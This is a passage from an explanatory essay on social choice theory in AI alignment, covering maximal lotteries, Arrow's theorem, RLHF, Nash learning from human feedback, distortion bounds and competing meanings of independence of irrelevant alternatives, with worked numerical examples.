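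Brandl and Brandt (2026) show that, under a few mild conditions, choosing maximal lotteries is the only rule with two further properties. The first is population-consistency, which means that if two separate groups would both choose a certain lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. The second, composition-consistency, concerns sets of near-identical alternatives. Random dictatorship has only the first of these properties.

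Voting also never hurts a person who compares lotteries in the way the theorem requires. According to Brandt's 2026 slides, rules that pick a single winner without chance cannot guarantee this if they always choose a response that beats every other by majority vote. They fail once there are at least four alternatives and 12 people. But maximal lotteries are not strategy-proof, so people can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings.

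### Whether people want what the theorem assumes

Developers who use the theorem don't have to ask anyone about lotteries. The theorem assumes that a person prefers whichever lottery is likelier to give the better response, so their ranking of the responses determines all their preferences between lotteries. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments by Butler and Pogrebna, published in 2018, which found significant evidence that people choose between lotteries in this way.

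This way of choosing ignores how bad the worse response is. Suppose one model gives an excellent answer to a medical question 60% of the time and a dangerous one 40% of the time, while another always gives an adequate answer. Under this rule, someone who ranks excellent above adequate above dangerous must prefer the first model, because it is more likely to give the better answer. Hardly anyone would choose a medical adviser this way. The assumption that people choose this way is more plausible for prompts where little is at stake, such as a request for a poem.

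It also means that a person with a perfectly coherent ranking of responses can have cyclic preferences between lotteries. Brandl and Brandt illustrate this with someone who ranks four responses A, B, C, D and considers three lotteries:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery X | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Lottery Y | 40% | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Lottery Z | 0 | 60% | 0 | 40% |

This person prefers X to Y, because Y gives the worst response 60% of the time. They prefer Y to Z, because Y gives a better response than Z 40% of the time and a worse one only 36% of the time. But they prefer Z to X, because 60% of the time Z gives B, which is better than X's response.

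A standard objection is that such a person is vulnerable to a money pump, in which they pay a little to swap Y for X, then X for Z, then Z for Y, and end up where they started with less money. Brandl and Brandt reply that the person would not need to trade if mixtures were also on offer. Choosing X with probability 1/11 and Y and Z with probability 5/11 each is a mixture that none of the three beats. This is a good reply if every mixture is available at once. A developer who only compares each new version of a model with the current one could still return to an earlier version, even though users preferred each version to the one before it.

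It is also unclear who experiences the lottery. A developer or regulator who looks at millions of conversations can sensibly judge a model by its whole distribution of answers, but a user who asks once sees a single answer and may not care what the model tells other people.

In Brandl and Brandt's original version of the example, the 100 people are delegates and the four options are budgets. The delegates can adopt a mixture of 1/6 of A, 1/6 of B and 2/3 of C as a single budget for everyone, which spends 25% on education and 30% on health. A language model cannot mix responses this way, because an answer that combines points from A, B and C is a new response, which people might rank above or below all the others. The lottery can therefore only give each user one of the original answers.

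For someone who asks only once, a lottery's fairness depends on the chance they had before the draw. A maximal lottery can give some people no chance of getting their favourite answer. The ten people who like D best never get it, and if 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the other 49% never get theirs. Random dictatorship would give those people a 49% chance. Anyone who thinks fairness requires chances in proportion to numbers therefore has a reason to prefer random dictatorship, even though it tends not to select compromises.

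A lottery is easier to defend when it is repeated. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that train several policies for people with different preferences and draw one of them for each answer. Over many answers, this preserves the population's diversity of views, which they consider particularly valuable for creative work. But a person who receives one bad medical answer is not helped by the good answers the model gives to others.

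### Chance left over from training

A maximal lottery uses chance only when no answer beats every other by majority. In ordinary RLHF, outputs stay partly random because the KL penalty keeps the model close to the starting model. For example, suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B, the reward model scores A two points higher, and the starting model gives both equal probability. With a KL penalty weight of β = 1, the trained model still gives B 12% of the time.

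When people do disagree, the randomness in a model's outputs need not reflect their disagreement. In the three-person Condorcet cycle, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of 1/3. But the fitted rewards are all equal, so a model that starts with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% keeps them after training. *Jackpot!* adds that in practice, random variation in training would give one response a slightly higher reward and push the model towards it. The KL penalty limits this by keeping the model close to its starting probabilities, which nobody chose as a fair compromise.

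The two kinds of chance can favour different responses. Among the 23 people in the earlier example, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery is therefore about 27% A, 64% B and 9% C. Reward learning gives C the highest score, so a model that starts with equal probabilities ends up with about 28% A, 35% B and 37% C when β = 1. A larger β would favour C even more. In the extreme case, strong training concentrates nearly all the probability on a few responses with high rewards, which Halpern and colleagues call preference collapse.

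This leftover chance does not avoid Arrow's problem either. In the two earlier three-person profiles, A's reward fell relative to C's only because B's position in the rankings changed. With β = 1, training leaves the ratio of A's probability to C's unchanged in the first profile and reduces it by more than a third in the second.

The temperature, which controls how random sampling is, can change the lottery again after training. At temperature T, the model raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose A, B and C in the example with 100 people are single tokens, and training has produced the maximal lottery of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 1/18, 1/18 and 8/9, and always answering B would beat this lottery by an expected margin of about 6.7. As the temperature approaches zero, the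 probability of C approaches one, although 55 of the 100 people prefer B to C.

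## Ending with a policy instead of a ranking

Arrow's theorem is about rules that must return a complete and transitive ranking. Users of a language model never see a ranking, because training ends with a policy, which gives them one answer at a time. If nobody uses the ranking, we may have no reason to require one, and the theorem depends on that requirement.

### Rankings, choices and lotteries

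Some AI systems do produce a ranking of the kind Arrow studied. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to their votes and lists the models in order of score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* points out that reward learning uses the same calculation. Arrow's theorem applies more directly to this leaderboard than to the training of the models it ranks.

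A rule could instead choose a single response. Independence then can't refer to a group ranking, but we can restate it in a form close to the definition in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. If the rule chooses A in one profile, it must not choose B in any other profile where everyone ranks A and B in the same way. (It may choose a third response.) The Pareto condition becomes a ban on choosing a response when everyone prefers some other one. If people can have any strict rankings of three or more responses, only dictatorships meet both conditions. To see why, we can recover a group ranking from the rule's choices:

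1. Take any two responses, A and B, and move both to the top of everyone's ranking without changing who prefers which. By Pareto, the rule chooses A or B. Say that the chosen one "beats" the other. By independence, the winner depends only on how people rank A and B.
2. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. Move all three to the top. The rule cannot choose B, because it chose A in a profile where everyone ranks A and B in the same way. It cannot choose C, because it chose B in a profile where everyone ranks B and C in the same way. So it chooses A. By independence, it then cannot choose C when only A and C are at the top, so A beats C.
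3. "Beats" is therefore a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies Pareto and Arrow's independence. By Arrow's theorem, it copies one person's ranking.
4. The rule always chooses that person's favourite, because the favourite beats every other response, and independence forbids choosing a response that loses to another.

This proof uses only one menu, the full set of responses. Other versions of the theorem let the menu vary and require the choice from each menu to depend only on people's preferences over that menu. Running a separate Borda count on each menu meets this condition. The impossibility returns only if choices from different menus must also be consistent.

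*Jackpot!* gives an example where the Borda count violates contraction consistency, which requires that removing an unchosen option not change the choice. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red wins with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. If a rule always chooses exactly one response, contraction consistency is enough to ensure that its choices follow a ranking. Whatever the rule chooses from A, B and C, it must also choose from each pair that contains it, so its choices from pairs cannot form a cycle. The condition matters in practice for language models because developers sometimes remove options by filtering out responses after training.

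A rule that may return several acceptable responses can avoid having a dictator. For example, it could return every response except those that everyone ranks below some other response, but it would then reject almost no responses when people disagree. Gibbard proved in 1969 that this problem is general. If the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be, Arrow's other conditions still give some set of people the power to impose any preference they all share. Each of them can also stop the group from ranking B above A by preferring A to B.

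*Jackpot!* suggests that a model's answers would be adequate if they stayed within the Smith set, the smallest set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it by majority vote. But suppose three people rank four responses, from best to worst, as ABCD, BCDA and CDAB. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so the Smith set contains all four responses, including D, even though everyone prefers C to D.

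A rule that outputs a lottery can share power among people, as the results on chance showed. It must still give up either equal treatment of compromises, as random dictatorship does, or transitive preferences between lotteries, as maximal lotteries do.

### The ranking inside the policy

One reply is that the policy still reflects a ranking. A reward model ranks every response, and under the policy formula, the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one follows the same order. Halpern and colleagues derive this for training that finds the best of all possible policies. Real training adjusts parameters that each affect many responses, so the order may not hold exactly.

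Suppose a short, a medium and a long response have rewards of 0, 2 and 1, and start with equal probabilities. If the parameters can only shift probability steadily towards longer or shorter responses, the best setting favours longer ones, so the long response gains the most probability even though the medium one has the highest reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) still ranks responses, even though it has no separate reward model. The logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for a response and the reference model's serves as the reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* treats DPO as equivalent to RLHF, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* shows that DPO cannot represent a Condorcet cycle either.

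The paper separates the error caused by cycles from the error caused by a model's features being too coarse to distinguish two responses. Richer features make responses easier to distinguish, but they can also reveal more cycles. In experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

Any policy ranks the responses, since we can list them by probability or by how much training raised their probability. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to every training method that takes in people's rankings, if we require this list to meet his other conditions, but it is not obvious that we should. When one response beats all others by majority vote, the maximal lottery gives every other response a probability of zero. Those other responses all tie, even if everyone prefers one of them to another, so the list violates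 Pareto. This does no harm, because the model never produces any of them. In ordinary RLHF the order matters more, because the model still produces responses with low rewards.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a preference model instead of giving each response a score. The model takes a prompt and two responses, y and z, and estimates P(y ≻ z), the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to z. This lets it represent cycles. Developers can start with a language model prompted to compare responses, then train it on human comparisons.

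The method extends these preferences to policies. P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a person prefers the response from π when each policy writes one. In the resulting game, two players pick policies π and π′ and receive payoffs P(π ≻ π′) and 1 − P(π ≻ π′), respectively. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can raise their payoff by changing only their own policy. Since the players are in identical positions, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. For a single prompt with finitely many responses, this policy is a maximal lottery.

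Win rates and expected rewards can rank policies differently even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy always gives a response with a reward of 1, while another gives a response with a reward of 10 in 20% of cases and a reward of 0 otherwise. The second has twice the expected reward, but people prefer its response only about 42% of the time. The two rankings have the same top policy if the developer can choose any policy, because always giving the best response is best by both measures.

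Munos and colleagues argue that Nash learning also responds more smoothly than RLHF to small changes in the population. Suppose 34% of people rank three responses A, B, C, 33% rank them B, C, A, and 33% rank them C, A, B. Reward learning scores A highest, so RLHF without a penalty would always produce A. If 1% of people move from the first group to the second, it would always produce B. The Nash policy would change only from 34% A, 32% B and 34% C to 34% A, 34% B and 32% C.

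In practice, developers also keep the policy close to the starting model. The regularised version of the game replaces P(π ≻ π′) with

P(π ≻ π′) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1/β) · KL(π′ ‖ π₀),

so each player pays for moving away from π₀. This game has exactly one equilibrium, π\*. Because π\* must be the best reply to itself, the calculation that gave the policy formula for RLHF also applies here:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β · P(y ≻ π\*)) / Z.

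The win rate of y against the final policy replaces the reward. Training therefore raises the probability of responses in order of their win rates, which is a Borda count with opponents drawn from the final policy.

This ranking is complete and transitive, satisfies Pareto and treats everyone equally, so it must violate independence. To see how, take the two three-person profiles from the first section and suppose the model starts with equal probabilities and β = 6. In the Condorcet cycle, each response keeps a probability of one third. In the second profile, B gets about 58%, C 25% and A 17%. A now has two-thirds of C's probability, although nobody has changed how they rank the two.

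A policy that always trains against its latest version can cycle without reaching the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead trains against a mixture of the current and starting policies. If the algorithm can set each response's probability exactly, the KL divergence from the equilibrium after T steps is at most 8β²/(T + 1). *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence under a more realistic model of how parameters determine a policy. It also identifies a possible instability in simple self-play, proposes a more stable method, and applies that method to language models.

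Munos and colleagues tested their approach on summarising text, with a large language model as the judge. One version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons. Plain self-play beat it in 48.9%, and a model trained only to beat the starting model did so in 14.8%. They don't claim this proves Nash learning is better, because the methods used different learned models of human preferences.

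### The colour experiments

*Jackpot!* compared RLHF with a method that approximates maximal lotteries through self-play. Both methods trained Gemma 2 2B, a small model, to answer one question about its favourite colour. For each population, the researchers generated 2,048 comparisons by sampling two colours and a person, then recording which colour that person preferred.

| Population | RLHF | Self-play method |
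| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people: red, green, blue; three people: blue, red, green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same people without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| A Condorcet cycle | Always one colour (green in this run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

These results match the theory closely, but the comparison was not entirely even. The self-play method used win rates calculated directly from the data, while RLHF had to learn a reward model first. The self-play method also trained for 30 passes instead of 4, and a tenth of each of its batches was colours drawn at random. Neither method had a KL penalty, which would have kept RLHF from settling on one colour so completely. The experiment used only three one-word answers, so it could not test whether either method generalises to responses that nobody has compared.

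In the second row, the researchers removed green from the menu, which tests contraction consistency, and the self-play method passed. The paper describes this as a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but Arrow's condition concerns changes in how people rank green.

### How much a rule can cost

A rule either meets Arrow's conditions or violates them, so his theorem doesn't measure how bad a violation is. *Distortion of AI Alignment* measures how much average utility a training method can lose. It assumes that each person values each response between 0 and 1, and prefers y to z with probability σ(η · (u(y) − u(z))). The larger η is, the more reliably people choose the response they value more. A method's distortion is the worst ratio, across all populations, between the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve and the average utility the method achieves with unlimited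 data. A method with a distortion of 2 can lose up to half the achievable average utility.

Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. For example, suppose η = 5. About 20% of people value response A at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses A, but the majority often chooses A by mistake, because it hardly cares. As a result, every pair of responses splits people evenly. A's average utility is 0.2 and every other response's is 0.08, but no method can tell from the comparisons which response is A. In general, the distortion of any method is at least

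D = (η/2) · (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)),

which is about 1.1 for η = 1, 2.5 for η = 5 and 5 for η = 10.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on distance from the starting model | Distortion with a limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and direct preference optimisation | At most D², and at least about η when η is large | Can grow exponentially with η |

Nash learning does as well as possible because its policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the relevant range, so this win rate can be converted into average utilities, though the conversion loses a factor of D. The proof for RLHF requires this conversion twice, which gives D².

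A limit on the distance from the starting model can make RLHF much worse. Suppose η = 10 and two people in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Everyone else values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1. C beats both A and B more than 99.9% of the time, but B beats C slightly more often than A does because of the two people who prefer B. If nearly all comparisons involve C, reward learning scores B above A. Now suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often and almost never produces C. The limit stops training from moving much probability to C, so RLHF shifts nearly all of it to B. The average utility is then about 0.0002, whereas always answering A would give about 0.1. Nash learning would choose A, because 73% of people choose A over B.

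This example requires the comparisons to come mostly from a different model than the starting one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* leaves open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the starting model itself. In the earlier example of a long chain of responses, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound even for a fixed η.

Arrow's theorem does not separate these two methods, since both produce rankings that violate independence. Judging rules by independence and Pareto can even favour a worse one, since a dictatorship satisfies both but can choose a response that is worthless to everyone except the dictator. Distortion, however, relies on comparing utilities between people, which Arrow's framework excludes, and its bounds describe worst cases rather than the losses in actual training.

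The unavoidable loss also differs from Arrow's impossibility in that it comes from missing information about how strongly people prefer one response to another, so better data can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences.

### Choosing among policies

A rule could treat policies, rather than responses, as the alternatives. Alamdari and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which for a chatbot means how often each pair of prompt and response occurs. All possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces, called the occupancy polytope. With one prompt and three responses, it is a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always gives the same response, and the other points are lotteries over the responses. A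 person's expected reward from a policy is a weighted sum of the coordinates of its point.

Because the polytope has infinitely many points, Alamdari and colleagues can't count the policies a person ranks below a given one. They instead measure the share of the polytope's volume that those policies occupy. A policy's Borda score is the sum of these shares over all people. Under another rule, max-quantile fairness, the goal is to find the policy whose smallest share is largest.

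They prove that some policy always gives everyone a share of at least 1/e, or about 37%. The polytope's centre of gravity is such a policy, because any flat cut through it leaves at least that share of the volume on each side. For example, suppose three people each dislike a different one of three responses and are indifferent between the other two. If the model gives each response a third of the time, each person prefers this to 4/9 of all lotteries, and no other lottery does better for all three. (The published example gives each person a favourite response instead, for which the share is 5/9.)

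Doubling one person's rewards changes none of these shares, so the method doesn't require comparing utilities between people. But it violates independence, because a share depends on how a person ranks all the other policies. With one prompt and three responses, a person's share for "always B" equals B's utility on a scale where their best response is worth 1 and their worst 0. The Borda score therefore reproduces the earlier example of added-up utilities, where the group switched from A to B because one person changed their opinion of B relative to C. Any three policies that do not lie on a line can be ranked in all six ways, so Arrow's theorem still applies to rules that rank policies.

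Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules in a simulation of inspecting five warehouses. Five people each cared about a different warehouse, and their rewards were on different scales. Maximising total reward produced a Gini index of 0.44 (zero means everyone does equally well), compared with 0.02 for max-quantile fairness. The simulation had only 243 situations and six actions, and some of the rules are computationally hard in general, so applying them to a language model would require drastic simplification.

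### Votes that a single model can imitate

Wojtowicz and colleagues use a much smaller space, the set of possible impacts. If people's utilities are weighted sums of known features, a model's impact summarises everything that affects their total benefits. They prove that the possible impacts also form a polytope, and that every impact inside it corresponds to a single parameter setting, ignoring changes that affect no choice. Each person's benefit is a weighted sum of the impact's entries, so maximising the total benefit is a linear optimisation problem. A developer can add constraints such as a minimum benefit for every person.

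This setting allows more strategyproof rules than Gibbard's theorem does. For example, a developer can hold a separate vote on each choice the model will face. If extra support for an option never makes it less likely to win, nobody gains by misreporting, because each vote affects only one choice and a person's benefit is the sum over all choices. Gibbard's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes people can rank the outcomes in any order, whereas here they must rank impacts by a weighted sum. Random dictatorship is the special case in which each option's probability is the share of people who prefer it.

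As in the earlier example with three prompts, separate votes satisfy independence but not transitivity. The single parameter setting that matches their total benefits is transitive, because its scores are weighted sums of features and so form a ranking. But it violates independence, because its answer to one prompt depends on people's opinions about other prompts.

A similar result is unexpectedly favorable to RLHF. Suppose that annotators always choose the response they prefer, and that the training comparisons match the choices the model will face. Fitting the scores then gives each person the same total benefit as they would get if a randomly drawn annotator chose the answer to each prompt, so RLHF is strategyproof. This holds only if the model chooses between two options with the probabilities that its fitted scores predict. Training that favors high scores more strongly changes the outcome.

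Random dictatorship can greatly reduce the average benefit. If 99 people prefer one option by 0.01 points and one person prefers the other by 100 points, it chooses the first option 99% of the time. People are then about 0.49 points worse off on average than with random answers, while always choosing the second option would make them 0.50 points better off. Wojtowicz and colleagues found smaller losses in real data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. But among the 2,387 annotators of language model responses, RLHF, random dictatorship and maximising total benefit each left some people worse off than random answers would. Requiring that everyone's benefit relative to random answers be at least zero prevents this, but it lowers the average.

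### Several answers at once

A model can also return several responses and let the user pick. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, compare k responses drawn independently from one policy with a single response from another. The k responses win if the user likes at least one of them at least as much as the single response. Cai and Zheng prove that for every k there is a policy that wins at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any other policy. The guarantee is 50% for one response, 67% for two and 90% for nine.

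The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player writes one response, and a randomly chosen user picks a favourite. In an equilibrium where everyone uses the same policy, each player wins with probability 1/(k + 1), and nobody can do better by switching policies. A rival therefore wins with at most that probability against k players using the equilibrium policy. No method can guarantee a lower limit, because if all rankings of a huge set of responses are equally common, a rival response drawn at random is the user's favourite of the k + 1 with a probability very close to 1/(k + 1).

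With k = 1, this game is the one in Nash learning, but drawing more samples from a Nash policy may not help. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, the Nash policy always answers A. A rival that answers B then wins 49% of the time, however many samples the Nash policy draws. Two samples from a policy that answers A or B with equal probability would win at least 87% of the time against any rival.

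Returning several responses avoids part of Arrow's problem, because people who disagree no longer need to accept the same answer. The developer must still make a collective choice about which responses to offer, and someone must pick from the list. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small model could predict each user's choice, but the model would need information about that user's preferences.

The guarantee also requires the policy to sometimes offer any response that is the favourite of more than 1/(k + 1) of people. With 99 responses, that threshold is 1%, so the policy must sometimes offer a dangerous answer that 2% of people like best. Letting users choose works well for poems, where the choice affects only the person who makes it, but it does not settle disagreements about answers that could harm others.

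## Three different conditions called independence of irrelevant alternatives

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for at least three conditions. Arrow's theorem assumes one of them, and reward models assume another.

- Arrow's independence compares two profiles. If every person ranks A against B the same way in both profiles, the group ranking must do so too. The menu does not change.
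- Luce's independence, which takes its name from the psychologist Duncan Luce, compares two menus. The probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B must be the same on every menu that contains both. People's preferences do not change.
- Contraction consistency also compares two menus while preferences stay the same. If a rule chooses A from a menu, it must still choose A after we remove options that it did not choose.

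### Changing the rankings or changing the menu

The five people who ranked colours earlier can illustrate Arrow's condition. Two of them rank red, green, blue, and three rank blue, red, green. Suppose the first two go off green and move it to the bottom. The Borda points change as follows:

| | First two people | Other three people | Red | Blue | Green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | red, green, blue | blue, red, green | 7 | 6 | 2 |
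| After | red, blue, green | blue, red, green | 7 | 8 | 0 |

Blue now leads red by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their view of red and blue. All three colours are on the menu throughout, so this is a violation of Arrow's independence. Reward learning makes the same switch. In the first profile, red's fitted reward is about 0.31 higher than blue's. In the second, blue's is about 0.41 higher than red's. (Green loses every comparison in the second profile, so its reward falls without limit.)

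*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* defines independence in Arrow's way but illustrates it by adding green to a menu of red and blue, which switches the Borda winner from blue to red. The example changes the menu and leaves everyone's ranking the same, so it shows a failure of contraction consistency. The paper's conclusion that RLHF violates independence is correct in both senses because the Borda count fails both conditions, though some other rules fail only one.

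### Rules that meet one condition and break another

Arrow helped create the confusion. To motivate his condition, he described an election in which a candidate dies after the vote, and argued that the choice among the surviving candidates should not depend on what voters thought of the dead one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is natural to assume the voters' preferences stay the same in this story and only the set of candidates shrinks. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another one, while Bordes and Tideman argued in 1991 that he had not.

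Suppose that green is the candidate who dies. The election officials could do either of two things:

- They could keep the original points. Red then wins by 7 to 6, as it would have done if green had lived, so the officials' rule meets contraction consistency. But if the first two voters had ranked green last, blue would have won. The result depends on opinions about a dead candidate, which violates Arrow's independence.
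- They could strike green from every ballot and recount. Blue then wins by three votes to two. Only the voters' rankings of the two survivors matter, as Arrow's independence requires. But green's death has changed the winner, which violates contraction consistency.

Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, names the two conditions separately, using a framework developed with David Schmeidler. "Independence of non-feasible alternatives" means that preferences about options off the menu don't affect the choice. "Independence of non-optimal alternatives" means that removing losing options doesn't affect it. Arrow's theorem relies on both. A rule that ranks all the alternatives once and then picks the highest available one from each menu automatically meets contraction consistency, so Arrow's requirement of a group ranking already includes it. His independence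 condition adds the independence of non-feasible alternatives.

In *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, Blin (1976) suggests that Arrow's condition would be more accurately called independence of *preferences for* irrelevant alternatives. Blin also discusses an apparent counterexample to the condition, adapted from Luce and Raiffa. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant prefers steak to spaghetti, but on learning that the restaurant also serves lobster, takes this as a sign of a good kitchen and orders spaghetti. This choice reasonably violates contraction consistency, but it does not violate Arrow's independence, because the diner's own ranking of steak and spaghetti has changed.

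Rules that use chance can show that Luce's independence is not equivalent to either of the other two conditions. In the table below, a rule meets Arrow's independence if its choice from a menu depends only on how people rank the options on that menu. A rule that uses chance meets contraction consistency if removing an option that had zero probability of being chosen doesn't change the other options' probabilities.

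| Rule for choosing from a menu | Arrow's independence | Contraction consistency | Luce's independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recount the Borda points for each menu | Yes | No | No |
| Count the Borda points once, over all alternatives | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fit a reward r to each alternative once, then choose with probabilities proportional to exp(r) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Draw a person at random and choose their favourite on the menu | Yes | Yes | No |
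| Use the maximal lottery for the menu | Yes | Yes | No |

Brandl and Brandt's profile of 100 people illustrates the last row. The maximal lottery there gives A and B equal probabilities, and removing D changes nothing. If only A and B are available, the maximal lottery chooses A for certain, because 70 people prefer it to B. The ratio of A's probability to B's therefore depends on which other options are available, which violates Luce's independence. A rule that always chooses one particular person's favourite meets all three conditions.

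### How the conditions are related

Luce thought of his condition as a version of Arrow's. In 1977 he called it "a natural probabilistic formulation" of Arrow's principle. Four years earlier, in a comparison of several conditions with the same name, Ray had put Luce's "in a different category altogether" because it concerns probabilities. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, quote both remarks and work out what Luce's condition amounts to. They prove that a rule meets it exactly when two things are true:

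1. The options with a positive probability are always the top options in one fixed ranking, which may contain ties. If we shrink the menu and at least one of these options remains, the ones that remain are exactly those with a positive probability on the smaller menu.
2. The remaining probabilities keep their proportions. For example, if A, B and C have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and we remove C, A must get 62.5% and B 37.5%.

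Luce's independence therefore implies contraction consistency. The two conditions are equivalent for a rule that always chooses a single option without using chance. Contraction consistency is much weaker for rules that use chance, because any rule that gives every option on every menu a positive probability satisfies it, whatever the ratios between the probabilities.

This supports Luce's remark for only one meaning of "Arrow's principle". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use the phrase for the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, a condition on choices from different menus that Arrow proposed in 1948 and again in 1959. The axiom applies to a single pattern of choices and does not involve profiles. The independence condition in the impossibility theorem is different, and the table shows that neither Luce's condition nor contraction consistency implies it.

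In a 1985–86 study, Pattanaik and Barrett assume Luce's independence and a probabilistic version of Arrow's independence as separate conditions. In their main results, individuals and the group choose with probabilities that satisfy Luce's independence. If the group also respects unanimity and satisfies the probabilistic version of Arrow's independence, there must be one person whose probabilities the group copies on every menu. Drawing a person at random to decide for the group avoids this kind of dictator only because it violates Luce's independence.

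### What reward learning assumes and what it violates

Luce showed that if every option has some chance on every menu, his condition is equivalent to giving each option a single score r. The probability of choosing y from a menu is then

exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r(z)) over every z on the menu).

We can find the scores by picking any option as a reference and scoring each of the others by the logarithm of its odds against the reference. Under Luce's independence, these odds are the same on every menu. With two options on the menu, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

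Standard reward learning therefore assumes Luce's independence and violates Arrow's. The two are compatible because Luce's condition concerns how people choose, while Arrow's concerns how the fitted rewards respond to people's rankings.

The two conditions are connected, however. If the Bradley–Terry model describes a population exactly, the difference between the scores of A and B is the log-odds that a random person prefers A to B. These odds depend only on how people compare A with B, so the fitted scores can violate Arrow's independence only if the model is wrong about at least one of the two profiles being compared. In the example with colours it is wrong about both, because it never allows one colour to win every comparison with another.

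Luce's independence is hard to test directly when annotators only ever see two responses, because any two responses appear together in only one set of options. But we can still check the assumption that each response has a single score, because it implies that the odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1.

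A trained model also satisfies Luce's independence if a developer filters its answers and rescales the remaining probabilities. Filtering out green leaves the ratio of red's probability to blue's unchanged. If the developer instead leaves green out of the comparisons before training, blue gets a higher reward than red.

### What it costs to assume Luce's independence

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, studied how training can fail when people's choices do not satisfy Luce's independence. Their first example is a set of messages that guess a person's favourite pet. Half of the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half of the choices when they are the only options. If we add "feline", the cat lovers should split between the two synonyms:

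| | Dog | Cat | Feline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people would choose | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| What Luce's independence predicts | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Under Luce's independence, "dog" and "cat" remain equally likely to be chosen after a second word for cats is added, which implies that some dog lovers will stop choosing "dog" because of the extra word. This problem is widespread in text because almost any response has paraphrases that are practically equivalent.

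Xu and colleagues then analyse a population with two types of people and two categories of response, such as conservative and liberal political commentary. People want a response from their own category and don't care which response in that category they get. The reward model has one score for each category.

Suppose 60% of people belong to the majority type, and every menu contains two responses from the majority's category and one from the minority's. The majority splits its choices evenly, so its two responses get 30% each and the minority's gets 40%. To reproduce these shares, the reward model must score the minority's response about 0.29 above the other two. If each menu had one response from each category, the shares would be 60% and 40%, and the majority's response would score about 0.41 higher.

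In the general version, the starting model writes all the responses on each menu. Let s be the probability that it writes a response from the majority's category, and let m be the number of responses on a menu. Xu and colleagues prove that if m is at least three, the minority's category gets the higher score, given enough data, whenever the majority's share of the population is below

(s − sᵐ) / (1 − sᵐ − (1 − s)ᵐ).

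This threshold is the average share of the menu that comes from the majority's category, counting only menus that contain both categories. If the categories had equal scores, Luce's formula would predict that people choose the majority's category at exactly this rate. When people choose it less often, fitting the formula lowers that category's score.

If 80% of the starting model's responses come from the majority's category, the thresholds are:

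| Responses on each menu | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.78 |

With pairs, the formula gives one half for every value of s, so any majority is safe. With larger menus, the problem gets worse if the starting model already writes mostly what the majority wants, because the majority then splits its choices among more responses.

In the simulations, the majority was 60% of the population and s was 80%. With large datasets, models trained on pairs consistently gave the majority's kind of response, while models trained on larger menus consistently gave the minority's. A 60% majority is exactly at the threshold for three responses, so the theorem guarantees this failure only for four or more. Direct preference optimisation fails under the same condition.

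The failure looks this extreme partly because the training objective's weight on reward grows with the amount of data, so the KL penalty eventually becomes negligible and even a small difference in scores decides the outcome. With four responses on each menu, the minority's category scores only about 0.30 higher. In the policy formula from the first section, a larger β means a weaker penalty. With β = 1, training would reduce the share of the majority's category from 80% to about 75%. With β = 10, and so a penalty one-tenth as strong, the share would fall to about 17%. The scores are in the wrong order in both cases, but the harm depends on how strongly the developer optimises for them.

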